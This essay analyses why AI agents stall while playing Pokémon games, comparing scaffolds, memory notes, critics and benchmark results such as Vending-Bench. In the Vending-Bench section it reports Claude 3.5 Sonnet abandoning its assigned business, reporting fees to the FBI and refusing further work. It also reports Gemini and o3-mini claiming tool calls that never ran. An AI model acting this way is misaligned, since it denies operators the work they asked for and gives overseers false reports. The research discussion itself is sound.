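Another viewer who followed the runs closely disputes the account of the switches, saying that Opus 4.6 could see that the switch tile looked different from the tiles around it and that Opus 4.5 probably could too. According to this viewer, Opus 4.6 sometimes wrote that the tile might be a switch, but more often assumed it was an item, which it tended to ignore, or dismissed it as floor decoration. It sometimes thought of finding the right tile before moving the boulder, but then got distracted by a ladder and went back to testing random positions or bumping into walls in search of invisible doors.

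The viewer compares Opus 4.6 with a child playing in the 1990s, who wouldn't know what a switch looks like either. But by this stage the child would remember what items look like, rule out that the tile is an item, and try it because it is the one walkable tile that looks different from the rest. On this view, Opus 4.6's problem was partly poor memory for images but mostly a failure of reasoning.

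The two accounts may be closer than they seem. "Could not see the switch" might just mean that Claude didn't recognise the tile as a switch, which nobody disputes. The viewer recalls that Opus 4.6 once wrote a note describing what a switch looked like, and that this helped it with the following puzzles until it deleted the note while tidying its memory. A written description could not have helped if the model couldn't make out the tile. But this is one person's uncertain recollection.

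Opus 4.7 also got stuck after seeing the switch. In the puzzle that took it nearly a day, its notes and saved screenshots both showed a switch to the left, but it needed most of that time to realise that it should keep trying to push the boulder left.

Opus 4.5's step counts also help show how much vision mattered. The tree at Erika's gym and the arrows in the hideout, the two clearest cases of Claude not noticing something in view, took about 17,000 of its 230,000 steps (7%), while Silph Co. and the Cinnabar Mansion took 70%. In Silph Co., Claude overlooked items, but it had a text label to go by and a false belief that gave it a reason to ignore them. In the mansion, it couldn't work out how pressing a switch changed the barriers, and it kept writing down wrong conclusions. Poor vision may have made that worse, because the player has to see which barriers are open. Even so, most of the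 delay in this run seems to have come from Claude's mistaken beliefs and its failure to keep track of things. Vision probably mattered more for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had trouble recognising a door.

Claude Fable 5's win in FireRed doesn't settle the matter in favour of vision, because the model also had its memory of the game. Anthropic says that it finished "with vision alone", but that phrase describes what the scaffold sent to the model. In his own test, Hu told Fable 5 to trust only the screen and its notes, not what it remembered about Pokémon, but it relied on its memory anyway. At step 78, just after choosing its first Pokémon, it wrote that its rival was about to pick Charmander and start a battle. It also wrote down which city to visit next, whom to talk to there and what to collect, 141 steps before the game gave it the parcel it was to collect. On Route 3, it recognised an opponent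 from his opening line about shorts and tried to recall which Pokémon he had.

In a follow-up, Hu attributes about half of the model's fluency in FireRed to memorised walkthroughs. With prior knowledge of what should be on the screen, a player can manage with weaker vision, so a win from screenshots alone is weaker evidence of good vision than it seems.

### People get stuck too

Early in 2025, Bradshaw wrote that Claude played worse than a six-year-old would. One reader objected that people also get stuck on trivial obstacles. At eight or nine, this reader couldn't leave the first room of Pokémon Red, which was also as far as an early Claude model got. To leave, the player has to stand on a carpet and press down. Enough children had the same trouble that the designers made the carpet stick out in FireRed.

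Others added that games seem intuitive only because developers repeatedly test them on people and remove the places where testers get stuck. Adults who don't play games often fail in the tutorials because they don't know the conventions regular players take for granted. If developers tested games on language models instead, the games would presumably be easier for models.

Skybox's *Ryan Plays Pokémon* (2026) describes a beginner of this kind. Ryan Easby asked his grandmother, who is almost seventy and has mostly played puzzle games, to try FireRed. He gave her advice but didn't explain the hidden rules. Early on, she wanted to talk to a shop's representative who was facing away from her, so she waited for him to turn round, which is polite in real life but unnecessary in the game. She fought the first gym leader without help and lost, although she chose an effective move straight away. After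 Easby suggested training a second Pokémon, she won the rematch and went on to Mt. Moon. Her mistake about the representative was as basic as many of Claude's. But she could ask Easby for help, and Claude normally has nobody to ask, so her progress is a poor measure of how a beginner would do alone.

Most of those who replied to the objection conceded that people make such errors but argued that people recover sooner. One person had played Pokémon games as a child without knowing English. They used a healing potion on a healthy Pokémon, saw no effect and concluded that potions were useless. They believed this until they either used one at the right moment by accident or got desperate enough to try everything. They were still confident that they had needed fewer actions than Claude, because after about five similar failures they would start to suspect that something was wrong with their approach.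 GamesRadar+ likewise points to the frustration a person would feel in Claude's place.

These are memories and opinions, and some other memories suggest the opposite. *On getting unstuck* describes its writer being stuck in Final Fantasy X for years and repeatedly failing one of the game's puzzles with a printed walkthrough in hand. Some people who reach a dead end stop playing, look up the answer or ask a parent. The scaffold doesn't let Claude do any of those things, so Claude can keep failing for weeks when a person would have quit.

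The two sides also disagree about which people to compare Claude with. One participant suggested people picked at random from anywhere on earth. Another replied that a model's programming is usually compared with that of programmers, and that experienced players are the right standard for games. A third proposed someone who has read everything on the internet about the game. Claude's errors look much worse by that standard, because a person who had read the walkthroughs would know that the Card Key is an item on the floor.

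## What kept a stall going, and what broke it?

Most of the mistakes that started a stall should have delayed the agent by only a few minutes. A tree that the agent overlooks is still there on its next lap, and a search for a road that doesn't exist ought to end when no road turns up. The agent lost days only when it repeatedly missed chances to correct the mistake, often because of something it had written itself.

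### How a guess became a fact

After each context reset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew its past only from a summary and its notes. Suppose it guessed that the way out of Cerulean City was in the southern wall and wrote that down. For the next few steps, its context still contained the reasoning that showed this was a guess. After the reset, only the note remained. Claude would search the wall, find nothing and write down which parts it still had to check, so after the next reset it would have two notes about the southern wall and none about anywhere else.

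Mistaken notes probably ruined the second public attempt. According to MrCheeze, a viewer who commented on Bradshaw's *So how well is Claude playing Pokémon?* (2025), the notes were wrong about both how far Claude had got and where it should go next. Mistakes about past progress are especially harmful because an agent that thinks it has finished an errand won't try to do it. The stream's operator said that some runs are just cursed, and set up a vote on whether to reset.

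Accurate notes didn't always help either. MrCheeze saw Claude write that it had thoroughly confirmed there was no way through an eastern wall, then try the wall again whenever it came into view. Claude also tended to go to the places its notes mentioned most often. Once it reached a ladder it had rarely got to before, but promptly ran back to see where a ladder it had seen hundreds of times led.

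Notes that keep sending an agent back to familiar places can waste far more time than forgetting does. Suppose that one of 20 places contains the exit. An agent that never checks the same place twice needs 10.5 tries on average. An agent that forgets every try and picks at random needs 20 on average, so forgetting roughly doubles the search. But if an agent's notes favor familiar places so heavily that it tries the right one only once in 200 visits, it needs 200 tries on average.

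Before the third attempt, Claude got a better memory system, with short-term and long-term files that it could edit and archive. Bradshaw's friend thought this improved its navigation. Then Claude blacked out, woke at a Pokémon Center on the near side of Mt. Moon, wrongly concluded that it had crossed, and deleted all its notes on the route through the cave.

The friend took this as evidence that the real weakness was executive function, the ability to set goals, rank them and keep a grasp of the situation. Sam Marks, who replied to the post, suspected that Claude's executive function was not that bad, and that its memory, especially its visual memory, was worse than a six-year-old's. It is hard to tell which weakness explains the deletion. It was a bad decision, but a player who remembered the last hour wouldn't have had to work out which side of the mountain it was on.

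### The blackout strategy

On the same attempt, Claude was looking for a way to Cerulean City that avoided the cave, and it let its team faint whenever it found itself deep inside. It kept doing this partly because fainting worked for the narrow aim of getting back to the near side of Mt. Moon. Hardly any other way back was faster, and fainting cost only money.

Engadget listed deliberate fainting among Claude's more novel solutions, while viewers treated it as a delusion. Both descriptions are fair, since the method was clever but the goal was wrong. On his blog, Justis Mills compares the episode to hill climbing, a search method that accepts only changes that bring immediate improvement. Such a search can stop on a small hill because reaching a higher one means going downhill first. To cross Mt. Moon, Claude had to stay in the cave with a tired team and no exit in sight, and fainting always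 looked better. Mills adds that more scaffolding could as easily have hurt as helped.

*Gemini 2.5* reports that Gemini 2.5 Pro also sometimes blacked out on purpose in Pokémon Blue instead of trying to leave a place on foot, so the strategy isn't unique to Claude or to Hershey's scaffold. It's a natural mistake in a game where the penalty for losing is so small.

Hershey told Engadget that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would still make a guess and spend hours acting on it, but that earlier models would have kept going more or less forever.

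### The same error in several places

Zhang's scaffold for Gemini stored the model's beliefs in more places than Claude's scaffold did. Gemini kept a primary, a secondary and a tertiary goal, plus plans for exploration, preparation and the make-up of its team. It also kept a summary of every 100 steps, which the scaffold condensed every 1,000 steps. A false belief could therefore be in a goal, a plan and up to ten summaries at once. If Gemini corrected one copy, it would read the others at the next step and might well change it back.

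Google calls this "context poisoning" and reports that it can take a very long time to undo and can lead the model to repeat ideas that any person would reject. In one case, Gemini proposed entering and leaving a house to see whether a guard blocking an entrance would move.

The search for Tea was harder to stop than an error caused by an ordinary false note, because the idea came from the model's training. Deleting every note would not have prevented Gemini from looking for Tea again the next time it met the thirsty guard, and it returned to the search at several points in the game. Before the second run, Zhang changed the prompt to tell Gemini to play as a complete newcomer and disregard prior knowledge of events and item locations. Google thinks this at least partly worked, since Gemini avoided several mix-ups with other Pokémon games, but that it may also have deprived the model of useful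 knowledge in a few critical places. The second run also used a newer version of the model, which may explain some of the improvement.

Pressing a switch in the Cinnabar Mansion opens some barriers and closes others, so a note that was correct when written could become false. If Claude Opus 4.5 wrote that the way east was blocked, the next press could open it. A useful note would have to record the position of the switch as well as the barrier. This problem probably explains much of the 112,000 steps Claude spent in the building.

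*Continual Harness* (Karten, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Gemini handled a similar puzzle better in Pokémon Crystal. (Zhang also runs the Gemini stream.) In an underground passage in Goldenrod City, Gemini wrote out a truth table for the switches, listing the possible settings and the result of each. Even with the table, the puzzle held Gemini up for days because it had skipped a conversation where a character gave the missing hint after a battle.

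### Does a longer history make an agent repeat itself?

Keeping the full history avoids errors from summaries, but it may also lead a model to repeat itself. Gemini 2.5 Pro can take in more than a million tokens (words or parts of words), but once the history grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, it tended to repeat past actions instead of making new plans. Google calls this observation anecdotal.

Phan, Mazeika, Zou and colleagues (2025) found much the same in text-only games. For *TextQuests*, they had models play 25 old text adventures for up to 500 steps each, with the whole history in view. As the history grew, past 100,000 tokens in some games, models more often repeated themselves, walked in loops, or hallucinated that they had picked up an item. In *Wishbringer*, most models struggled to get back down a cliff they had just climbed, even though they only had to reverse the directions they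 had used on the way up, which were still in the history.

Neither observation shows that length causes repetition. A stuck agent fills its history with the same few moves, so repetition also produces long, repetitive histories. Later parts of a game also tend to be harder, which could cause repetition too. Separating these explanations would require starting the same model from the same point in a game with a short history and with a long one. TextQuests kept the whole history in every run, so it doesn't include this comparison.

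*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) came closer to a test. Nine models ran a simulated vending machine business, most of them five times. The model starts with $500, pays a $2 daily fee, orders stock by email, sets prices, and tells a second agent when to fill the machine. It gets only the latest 30,000 tokens of its history, though it can also keep notes. Some runs made a good profit, but every model also had runs in which it derailed and stopped selling.

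The timing data don't establish whether a full window caused these failures. If it did, sales should stop at around the time the window fills up. Backlund and Petersson found almost no correlation between the two dates across the nine models (0.167, where 0 means no linear relationship and 1 a perfect one), but this figure depends heavily on one model. Gemini 2.0 Pro stopped selling on day 25 and filled its window on day 111. Its average and worst results are identical to the cent, so they probably come from a single run. Without it, the correlation among the other eight models is about 0.81. Even this higher correlation doesn't prove that full windows caused the failures, because a model that uses fewer tokens per simulated day will tend to reach both dates later.

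The gaps between when each model's context window filled and when it stopped selling are better evidence. On average, Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept selling for 51 days after its window was full, while the amount of text it read no longer grew. Claude 3.5 Haiku stopped selling 24 days before its window was full. So a full window is neither necessary for a breakdown nor enough to cause one immediately.

Backlund and Petersson also tested one small model, GPT-4o mini, with windows of 10,000, 30,000 and 60,000 tokens, and it did worse with larger windows. This fits Google's observation that a long history can be a handicap. But the results varied a lot between runs, and no agent in the experiment had a context close to 100,000 tokens.

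Breakdowns usually began with a false belief about the state of the business. An email would give an order's due date, and the model would assume that morning that the goods were there, although they might arrive later in the day. When it told the second agent to fill the machine, it got an error. It could have waited, but in its shortest run Claude 3.5 Sonnet decided that the system had failed and declared the business closed. When the daily $2 fee continued, it reported the charges to the FBI as a cybercrime and then refused to do anything more. Viewers of the Claude stream were discussing this paper within weeks of its release because the third attempt at Mt. Moon reminded them of it.

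### Panic, and goals that look close

Google describes another pattern that made Gemini play worse. When its Pokémon were low on health or had few uses of their moves left, its reasoning kept returning to the need to heal or get out of the cave. During these stretches, Gemini sometimes stopped using the pathfinder, the helper that planned its routes. Google uses "panic" to name this pattern in the text, which occurred often enough that viewers pointed it out as it began.

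The report on Gemini claims only a correlation between panic and poor reasoning. A team is most likely to run low on health in a long, difficult cave, where an agent would play badly anyway. The cave's difficulty explains less well why Gemini forgot the pathfinder, because Gemini needed it most there.

The layout of the game prolonged some stalls too. Google uses the term "topological trap" for a place where the goal looks close but can only be reached by a long detour. On one floor of Team Rocket's hideout, for instance, the stairs and an item lie to the south, but the player has to go the long way round to reach them. The arrow tiles that Opus 4.5 overlooked in the same hideout fit this pattern, since they led away from the elevator. Bradshaw noted that in Mt. Moon, Claude 3.7 Sonnet always took the obvious wrong route because it was closer.

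The pathfinder, which is also Gemini, solved the hideout maze on the first try when it had to plan the whole route at once. Agents seem to get stuck when they decide a few moves at a time, because they then favour moves towards the goal.

### A tool that never ran

The clearest recorded case of a silent failure occurred on 29 August 2025 in Yellow Legacy, when Gemini used a broken tool for three and a half hours without detecting the fault. By then, Zhang's scaffold let Gemini write its own tools.

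Gemini was trying to reach the Power Plant and opened a menu to use Fly, a move that carries the player to a town they have already visited. It kept overshooting the correct menu entry, so it deleted an old tool and wrote a new one meant to choose and press the right button automatically. It also wrote itself a note that it must use the new tool and trust its output.

To run such a tool, Gemini had to enter the word "tool" in the field for button presses. Instead, it reasoned that it needed to scroll down the list of towns and entered "Down". The scaffold then ignored the tool, pressed Down and returned control without indicating an error. Gemini wrote in its reasoning that the tool had run and had recommended Down. It sent exactly the same request 842 times in a loop that lasted 1,003 steps.

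During the loop, Gemini regularly wrote assessments of its own play. About 200 steps before the end, it worked through a checklist that included untested assumptions and confirmation bias, the tendency to see only what supports an existing belief. It wrote that it was mindful of this bias and that going through the menu would test whether it could fly to the Power Plant. This was a sensible test, but Gemini never questioned whether the tool was running, and it had written itself a note to trust the tool.

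The loop ended when the cursor came back to Lavender Town, where Gemini was standing. Gemini concluded that it had now seen every destination and that the Power Plant wasn't among them, so it closed the menu and walked. Karten and colleagues place the loop on Route 4 near Cerulean City, but the location in the log is Lavender Town, which also fits the walk north to Route 10. Their account also doesn't explain why the loop lasted 842 presses, which should have gone round a list of about a dozen towns many times. Either many of the presses did nothing, or Gemini failed to notice each time the list started again.

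In its worst Vending-Bench run, o3-mini began to write that it was moving on to the next day without calling the tool that does so. It never managed another tool call in the roughly 1,300 messages before the simulation ended. The only reply it got was an automatic reminder to continue by using its tools.

A simple program could have caught the loop at the Power Plant. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) proposes a method for detecting "meltdown", which it defines as the change from coherent but incorrect behaviour to incoherent looping, self-contradiction and made-up tool results. The method tracks the entropy of the agent's recent tool calls, a measure of how varied they are. Each kind of call that makes up a share *p* of the calls in a window contributes −*p* log₂ *p*, and the entropy is the sum. Four kinds of call in equal numbers give 2 bits, and a single call repeated throughout gives 0. If the monitor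 had compared Gemini's requests by their contents, the entropy it measured would have dropped to almost 0. The search for Tea would have been much harder to detect this way, because Gemini was walking, fighting and talking much as usual.

### What the critic achieved

According to another of Bradshaw's commenters, Claude's 69 hours around Mt. Moon ended after the critic correctly pointed out that Claude was in a loop. Claude then decided to go through the cave and reached Cerulean City. Bradshaw wrote only that Claude had escaped the blackout strategy "somehow", so the evidence for the critic's best-known success is one viewer's comment. If the critic was running throughout, it had failed to stop the loop for most of three days.

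Gemini's critic has a mixed record too. It reviewed play every 25 steps, or roughly 1,470 times in the second run, but it didn't stop Gemini from repeatedly crossing Victory Road on foot. Google also lists the critic and Gemini's goals among the causes of Gemini's fixations. The critic read the same context as the player, so if the goals and summaries contained a false belief, its advice could repeat it.

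One reader of Bradshaw's post suggested giving this job to a model with a clean context, which would see only a short summary of the recent steps. That should make repetition easier to spot. It would do less for a derailment, since the summary would come from an agent that believed in the goal. (Hershey later removed Claude's critic altogether.)

### Coming back, trying everything, and luck

Opus 4.5 found its way into Erika's Gym only after leaving and coming back, and Opus 4.7 worked out where to use the Card Key only after doing the same.

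A break may help because a context reset removes the model's failed attempts from its history, or because the agent arrives from another direction and sees a different part of the screen. If the old attempts are the problem, a developer could clear the history and leave the character where it is. Nobody seems to have tried this on a stuck run and compared the results.

Other stalls ended because the agent ran out of preferred ideas and tried one it had avoided. In Crystal, Gemini 3 Pro at first treated the pits in the Olivine Lighthouse as dangerous. When the safer options had all failed, it stepped into a pit and went on to clear the tower. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with the same scaffold, got stuck there on a series of bad assumptions and needed 16,403 steps to win the badge.

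Gemini 2.5 Pro got off the Cycling Road in Blue in a similar way. It was stuck on a tile whose only exit was north, up the slope. A person can escape by pressing buttons quickly, but Gemini couldn't because the scaffold paused between presses. It tried walking, an item called Escape Rope and the move Dig, all of which fail there, and then the move Fly, which worked. Google argues that the idea of using Fly can't have come from the training data, because the situation never arises in the ordinary game. Gemini was also lucky that one of its Pokémon already knew Fly.

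Trying everything works only while the list of options is short. It got Opus 4.6 past the first boulder puzzle in Victory Road but failed on the later ones. The agent also has to keep producing new options, and in Yellow Legacy, Gemini did this less the longer it was stuck. Karten and colleagues found that it wrote most of its new tools within 50 to 200 steps of meeting an obstacle, and that after 500 steps it had stopped writing them and gone back to repeating itself.

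Repeated attempts worked when the agent changed its plan between them. Gemini needed around 20 attempts at the Elite Four in Yellow Legacy, and reached the Champion four times before it won. Over about 22,000 steps, it kept rewriting the instructions for its battle helper, at one point starting again from a much shorter version.

Chance ended some of the longest stalls. Opus 4.5 probably picked up the Card Key by chance, and when it finally found the key in the Cinnabar Mansion, Bradshaw's friend thought of monkeys typing Shakespeare. In Vending-Bench, Gemini 2.0 Flash recovered even more strangely. It had declared its business a failure at message 245, and more than 700 messages later it was begging for something to do. It then began a story about an agent with nothing to lose, and had the character check its inbox. This led the model to notice the date on a delivery email and realise that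 the goods had arrived. It filled the machine and made some sales.

Luck can get an agent past one obstacle, but it can't finish the game. Bradshaw's post originally said that random button presses could beat Pokémon Red and had done so. Bradshaw corrected the claim after readers objected that the game has too many bottlenecks and too many ways to throw away something essential. Claude could wait for luck in Silph Co. because it was playing competently the rest of the time.

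### Help from the developer

Some stalls ended because someone changed the scaffold. Zhang was still adjusting his during the first Gemini run, according to *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*. In Victory Road, Gemini solved two of the four boulder puzzles on its own and made slow progress on the other two. Zhang then added another instance of Gemini to help with boulder puzzles, with a prompt that explained how boulders move and what a valid solution looks like. With this helper, Gemini solved some of the hard puzzles on the first attempt.

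The helper was the same model as the player and differed only in having a narrower task. *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, Zhang's project page, says that Gemini could occasionally solve such puzzles without it. The first run might therefore have finished anyway, an unknown number of days later. After an operator steps in, viewers can't find out whether the agent would have freed itself.

Bradshaw's friend guessed in March 2025 that Claude would be ten times further through the game if a person gave it some guidance perhaps once an hour. Nobody tested this, but it is plausible for stalls caused by one false belief. One sentence about Route 4 might have saved most of the 69 hours. The guess is less plausible for the Cinnabar Mansion, where Claude would have needed new instructions after every few switches.

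### The price of giving up

Many of these escapes came from a change of tactics, but changing tactics can also set a stuck agent back. The strongest example is Dig, which viewers consider a hazard for every Claude model that has had it. After digging its way out of a cave, Claude had to repeat everything it had done inside, which could take a long time because of its poor memory. Gemini also tended to use Dig or an Escape Rope when it panicked.

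If giving up on a puzzle sends the agent back to the start of a cave, the number of attempts it needs grows quickly with the number of puzzles. Suppose a cave has four puzzles in a row and the agent has an even chance of solving each one before it gives up. It needs 30 attempts on average to solve all four if it restarts from the first puzzle each time it gives up, but only eight if it can return to the same puzzle. Good notes on the solved puzzles, such as those Opus 4.7 had in Victory Road, reduce the number of extra attempts.

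Even without Dig, Opus 4.7 gave up on places more readily than earlier models. This helped within a puzzle, because it dropped a failing approach and tried another, but it was less useful when Opus 4.7 left the dungeon altogether. One viewer saw it lose time walking back and forth between dungeons that it was capable of finishing one at a time. The viewer thought it was having no more trouble in Rock Tunnel than earlier models had, and would have done better to carry on.

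Whether a stuck agent should leave an area depends on where the solution is. Rock Tunnel and the boulder puzzles contain everything the player needs, so an agent there should stay and vary its approach. In Cerulean City, Claude 3.7 Sonnet needed to visit Bill, who lives outside the city, so searching along the walls couldn't help. But an agent that has found no way forward has to decide whether to leave when it can't easily tell whether it has overlooked something nearby or needs something from elsewhere.

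## How much of the gap between the streams was due to their scaffolds?

An agent can more easily decide whether to leave an area if it has a record of where it has looked. In 2025, Zhang's scaffold kept such a record for Gemini, as a map, while Hershey's scaffold for Claude had nothing like it. In the second half of April that year, Gemini was nearly twice as far through the game as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, after about 68,000 actions compared with Claude's 215,000.

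Some Google employees presented this as a win for Gemini. Zhang saw no obvious difference in ability between the two models, and *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?* mostly agrees with him. Bradshaw's friend tested both models and OpenAI's o3 on a scaffold built from Hershey's basic code, and described the results in *Research Notes* (2025). With so little help, models from all three companies struggled to get out of the first room. The friend's early impression was that Gemini recognised objects slightly better and drew itself better maps, while Claude gave up on hopeless goals sooner. If the models were that close, most of the gap must have come from the scaffolds or from luck.

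At least one advantage came from the model itself. After the third gym, the way on from Cerulean City is behind a small tree on the east side of town, and Gemini remembered this from its training data. The friend later said this was why Gemini's first run got so much further than Claude's. That seems too strong, because the scaffold also helped Gemini by labelling the trees that Cut can remove as "cuttable" in the map data.

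### The parts of each scaffold

The table compares the scaffolds part by part. A dash means there is no reliable description. The GPT column is the least certain because it relies on one brief account by Bradshaw's friend.

| Part | Claude, Red | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Blue | GPT-5.1, Crystal | Stall it can prevent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data from game memory | Location and a few other facts | Position, team, map details | – | Acting on a misread screen |
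| Labels | Walkable tiles, people and items | Type of each explored tile, doors and ladders | Markers that the model places | Walking past a tree or an arrow tile |
| Map of explored areas | None | Text map with a count of visits to each tile | Map that fills in during play | Searching the same rooms again |
| Route planning | To a spot on the screen | To any explored tile | By a navigator that reasons out routes | Wandering in a maze |
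| Specialist helpers | None | Pathfinder and boulder helper | The navigator | Failing one kind of puzzle for days |
| Running code | – | Only in later runs | – | Slips in a long route worked out by reasoning |
| Prompt | General advice, which Hershey later cut | Explore; in the second run, also play as a newcomer | Explore first | Half-finished searches, false memories of other games |
| Critic | Yes, until Hershey removed it | Every 25 steps | – | Repeating the same moves |

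Data from the game's memory mostly prevents short stalls. Guild of Scientific Troubadours' *AI can't beat Pokémon* quotes Hershey saying that Claude tried to walk into walls all the time. An agent that reads its coordinates at every step can at least tell that it hasn't moved.

Labels can almost replace vision. Zhang removed all images from the model's input during part of a Gemini run, and *Gemini 2.5* reports that the model played about as well without them. The text input already identified which tiles were water, grass, arrow tiles or trees it could cut. When Opus 4.5 circled Erika's gym for days, it was overlooking a tree that Gemini's map data would have included. Labels that a model writes for itself are less reliable. In the friend's experiment, they stopped a model from forgetting places it had seen, but one wrong label could mislead it for hundreds of actions.

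Zhang's map counts how often the character has stood on each tile, so an agent can see from the counts that it keeps returning to the same rooms. The prompt also tells Gemini to explore, and the gaps in the map show it where to go. After its first win, Gemini kept playing and got lost in Mt. Moon again. Bradshaw suspected that the complete map was now a handicap because it had no gaps left to guide Gemini in the right direction.

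Prompts can target specific mistakes. Zhang's prompt, for example, included an instruction for Gemini to use Surf when a long route crossed water. Prompts can also guard against errors in an agent's own notes. In an early test by Hu, a small model wrote in its notes that all movement directions failed. It then relied on that note rather than the screen for more than 1,800 steps, until Hu abandoned the run. Hu's prompt now describes notes as past guesses and instructs a model whose notes describe it as stuck to take a fresh look at the screen and try something.

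The critic is the part of the scaffold most likely to cause the problem it is supposed to prevent, because a message that breaks a loop could also contain bad advice that starts a derailment. Besides pointing out errors, Gemini's critic wrote a "walkthrough" suggesting what to do next, based only on what the model remembered about the game. Zhang warns on the project page, *Gemini Plays Pokemon*, that this advice was often wrong or incomplete.

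### A day in a maze, or two steps

The map and the pathfinder probably made the largest difference. Suppose an agent has to cross a cave it has already explored, perhaps after blacking out, and the route to the exit is 90 tiles long. A Game Boy screen shows ten tiles by nine with the character near the middle, so Claude's navigator can't reach a spot more than about five tiles away in any direction. If each call moves the character five tiles along the route, a perfect player needs 18 calls.

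Claude has to choose each spot without seeing what lies beyond the edge of the screen. Suppose half its choices take it five tiles forward and half take it five tiles back, except at the entrance, where it can only go forward. The average crossing then takes 18², or 324, steps. In a cave where the obvious way is wrong, Claude may choose correctly less than half the time. If only 42% of its choices are right, the average rises to about 6,200 steps, or more than a day at 15 seconds per step. With a context reset every 30 steps, Claude would also go through about 200 resets and could easily forget why it was crossing the cave.

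With Zhang's scaffold, Gemini sets the exit as its destination and the pathfinder plans the whole route from the stored map. Zhang prompted the pathfinder to simulate a route-finding method such as breadth-first search, which lists every tile the character can reach in one move, then in two, and so on until the list includes the exit. A wrong turn during planning uses no steps in the game. One viewer who followed both streams estimated that Gemini could cross a known maze in one or two steps, while Claude might need all day.

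The saving is mostly on return trips. Zhang didn't let Gemini use the pathfinder to enter unexplored tiles, so it still had to find the exit of a new cave itself. But Claude 3.7 Sonnet spent much of its time around Mt. Moon going back into a cave it had already left, where a stored map would have helped.

In April 2025, Bradshaw thought Claude arguably had the better navigation tool. Claude's navigator is an ordinary program, so it always reaches the chosen spot if a route exists, whereas Gemini planned many of its routes itself and its pathfinder could make mistakes. This is true over a few tiles, but in the example the navigator never fails, and all the lost steps come from choosing the wrong spot.

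### Gemini's first two runs of Blue

Gemini had no pathfinder for the first 17 days of its first run, and it got stuck in a maze of arrow tiles on floor B3F of Team Rocket's hideout. Zhang told it directly to stay on that floor and solve the maze, but Gemini left anyway. On 14 April 2025 he added a pathfinder, and Gemini solved the maze. Within about a week it had reached the Safari Zone.

Zhang also edited the prompt during the run to discourage Gemini from planning routes across several floors, because it had begun to hallucinate when it did. The Decoder's *Google's reasoning LLM Gemini 2.5 Pro beats Pokémon Blue* adds that he limited Gemini's use of escape items and corrected glitches. Later he added the helper for boulder puzzles. His project page says his only specific hint was that Gemini had to talk to one member of Team Rocket twice to get a key, which a bug in the original game makes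 necessary. The instruction to stay on floor B3F looks like a second one, although Gemini ignored it.

Zhang had a complete scaffold by the time of the second run. He started that run on 17 May, then restarted it on 22 May with minor improvements so that viewers could watch it alongside a new Claude model. The second run took half the hours and about a third of the actions of the first. The ratios differ because each action took longer, about 40 seconds on average compared with 27. Gemini may have called its helpers more often, written more before acting, or sent more presses at a time. If it did more in each action, the drop in actions overstates the improvement.

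The missing pathfinder can't explain the whole difference. When Gemini's first run reached the Safari Zone, its counter showed about 68,000 actions, and it finished at about 106,500. The rest of the game, with the pathfinder available throughout, therefore took about 38,500 actions, more than the entire second run (36,801). If Google's total includes the early actions that the stream's counter missed, the rest took perhaps 32,500, which is still close to the second run's total. Even if the pathfinder had cut the early game to almost no actions, the first run would have taken about as long as the second.

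Something else must have made the late game faster. In the second run, Gemini had the boulder helper from the start, was prompted to play as a newcomer, and needed 12 fewer visits to the Safari Zone. The second run also used a May version of the model instead of a March one. All of these changed at once, so we can't tell from the two runs how much each one contributed. Luck could account for some of the difference too, especially in the Safari Zone. The second run was harder in one respect, because Gemini went through the Seafoam Islands, optional caves it had bypassed in the first run, which Google says are probably the most challenging in the game.

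To separate the effect of the model from that of the scaffold, someone would have to run both versions of the model with both the early and the finished scaffold. Google compared different models on one scaffold and found that the model made a large difference. But even all four runs might not fully separate the two effects, because the scaffold's pathfinder is itself an instance of Gemini, so a better model also improves the scaffold. When Google used the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash, the pathfinder often failed to find even fairly simple routes.

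The second run shows that Gemini could finish the game without changes to its scaffold during the run. This was uncertain after the first run, because Zhang had adjusted the scaffold for one obstacle after another, and a change that helped in Victory Road might have caused trouble in Mt. Moon.

### Gemini with less help

Critics complained that Zhang's elaborate scaffold had helped Gemini too much, and his later runs finished Pokémon games with progressively simpler scaffolds. For the Blue run that ended around March 2026, he removed the map, the ready-made pathfinder and boulder helper, and the data on which tiles the character could walk on. Gemini could still write short Python programs to plan its routes.

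Bradshaw's friend considers this scaffold comparable to Claude's. It gave less help in some ways, since Claude's scaffold included a ready-made navigator and showed which tiles were walkable. The ability to run code might make up for this, but only if the model wrote a good program.

At about the same time, Opus 4.6 was stuck in Victory Road. So the scaffolds may explain most of the gap in April 2025, but they explain much less of it a year later. Better vision is a more likely reason for Gemini's lead. The friend thought that Opus 4.7, the first Claude model to finish the game, had only just matched the vision Gemini had a year earlier.

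This comparison is limited because the main public record of the run, a set of notes on the stream, doesn't break down where Gemini spent its steps. The March win also probably came from a newer model than 2.5 Pro, since Zhang was using Gemini 3 Pro in other games by late 2025. The win shows that a recent Gemini model can succeed without the map, but 2.5 Pro may well have needed it.

The Crystal results are even harder to interpret. GPT-5.1 finished in 108 hours and Gemini 3 Pro in about 424, but each model played with the scaffold of its own stream's developer. The developers of the three main streams get free access only to the models on their own streams, so none of them can cheaply run all the models with the same scaffold.

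### Changes to Claude's scaffold

Claude's scaffold has stayed simpler than Gemini's original one, but Hershey has changed it fairly often. A change log for Opus 4.5, which Joshua Levine quotes on the forum LessWrong, lists several changes to the navigator. It could now cross water and use side entrances to the small gatehouses between routes. It also treated arrow and teleport tiles as obstacles, because they could otherwise carry the character off a planned path without the model being able to notice. If the character did step on an arrow tile, the scaffold waited for the character to stop moving before taking the next screenshot.

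Opus 4.5 therefore had a slightly easier version of Team Rocket's hideout than the earlier models that got stuck there. But Hershey removed several tailored prompts at the same time, so the model had less advice than its predecessors.

For Opus 4.7, he added a tool that enlarges part of the screen and another that saves screenshots for later reference. The first helped Claude tell which way the arrows pointed in the hideout. The second helped it identify the Pokémon Center in Cerulean City from a saved screenshot.

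Hershey also relaxed the limits on button presses and memory files, which he had set to prevent mistakes. By then he had removed the critic, the hints about what was on the screen and much of the general advice in the prompt. It's hard to say whether Opus 4.7 had more or less help overall than earlier models.

The new rule on button presses distorts step comparisons between Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 more than any other scaffold change. It lets Claude press A several times in one step during conversations and menus, which Claude couldn't do before. Opus 4.6 would have needed 12 steps for a conversation that takes 12 presses, while Opus 4.7 could finish it in three steps of four presses each. If Opus 4.7 reached a milestone in half as many steps, readers couldn't tell whether it had found a better route or got through the text faster.

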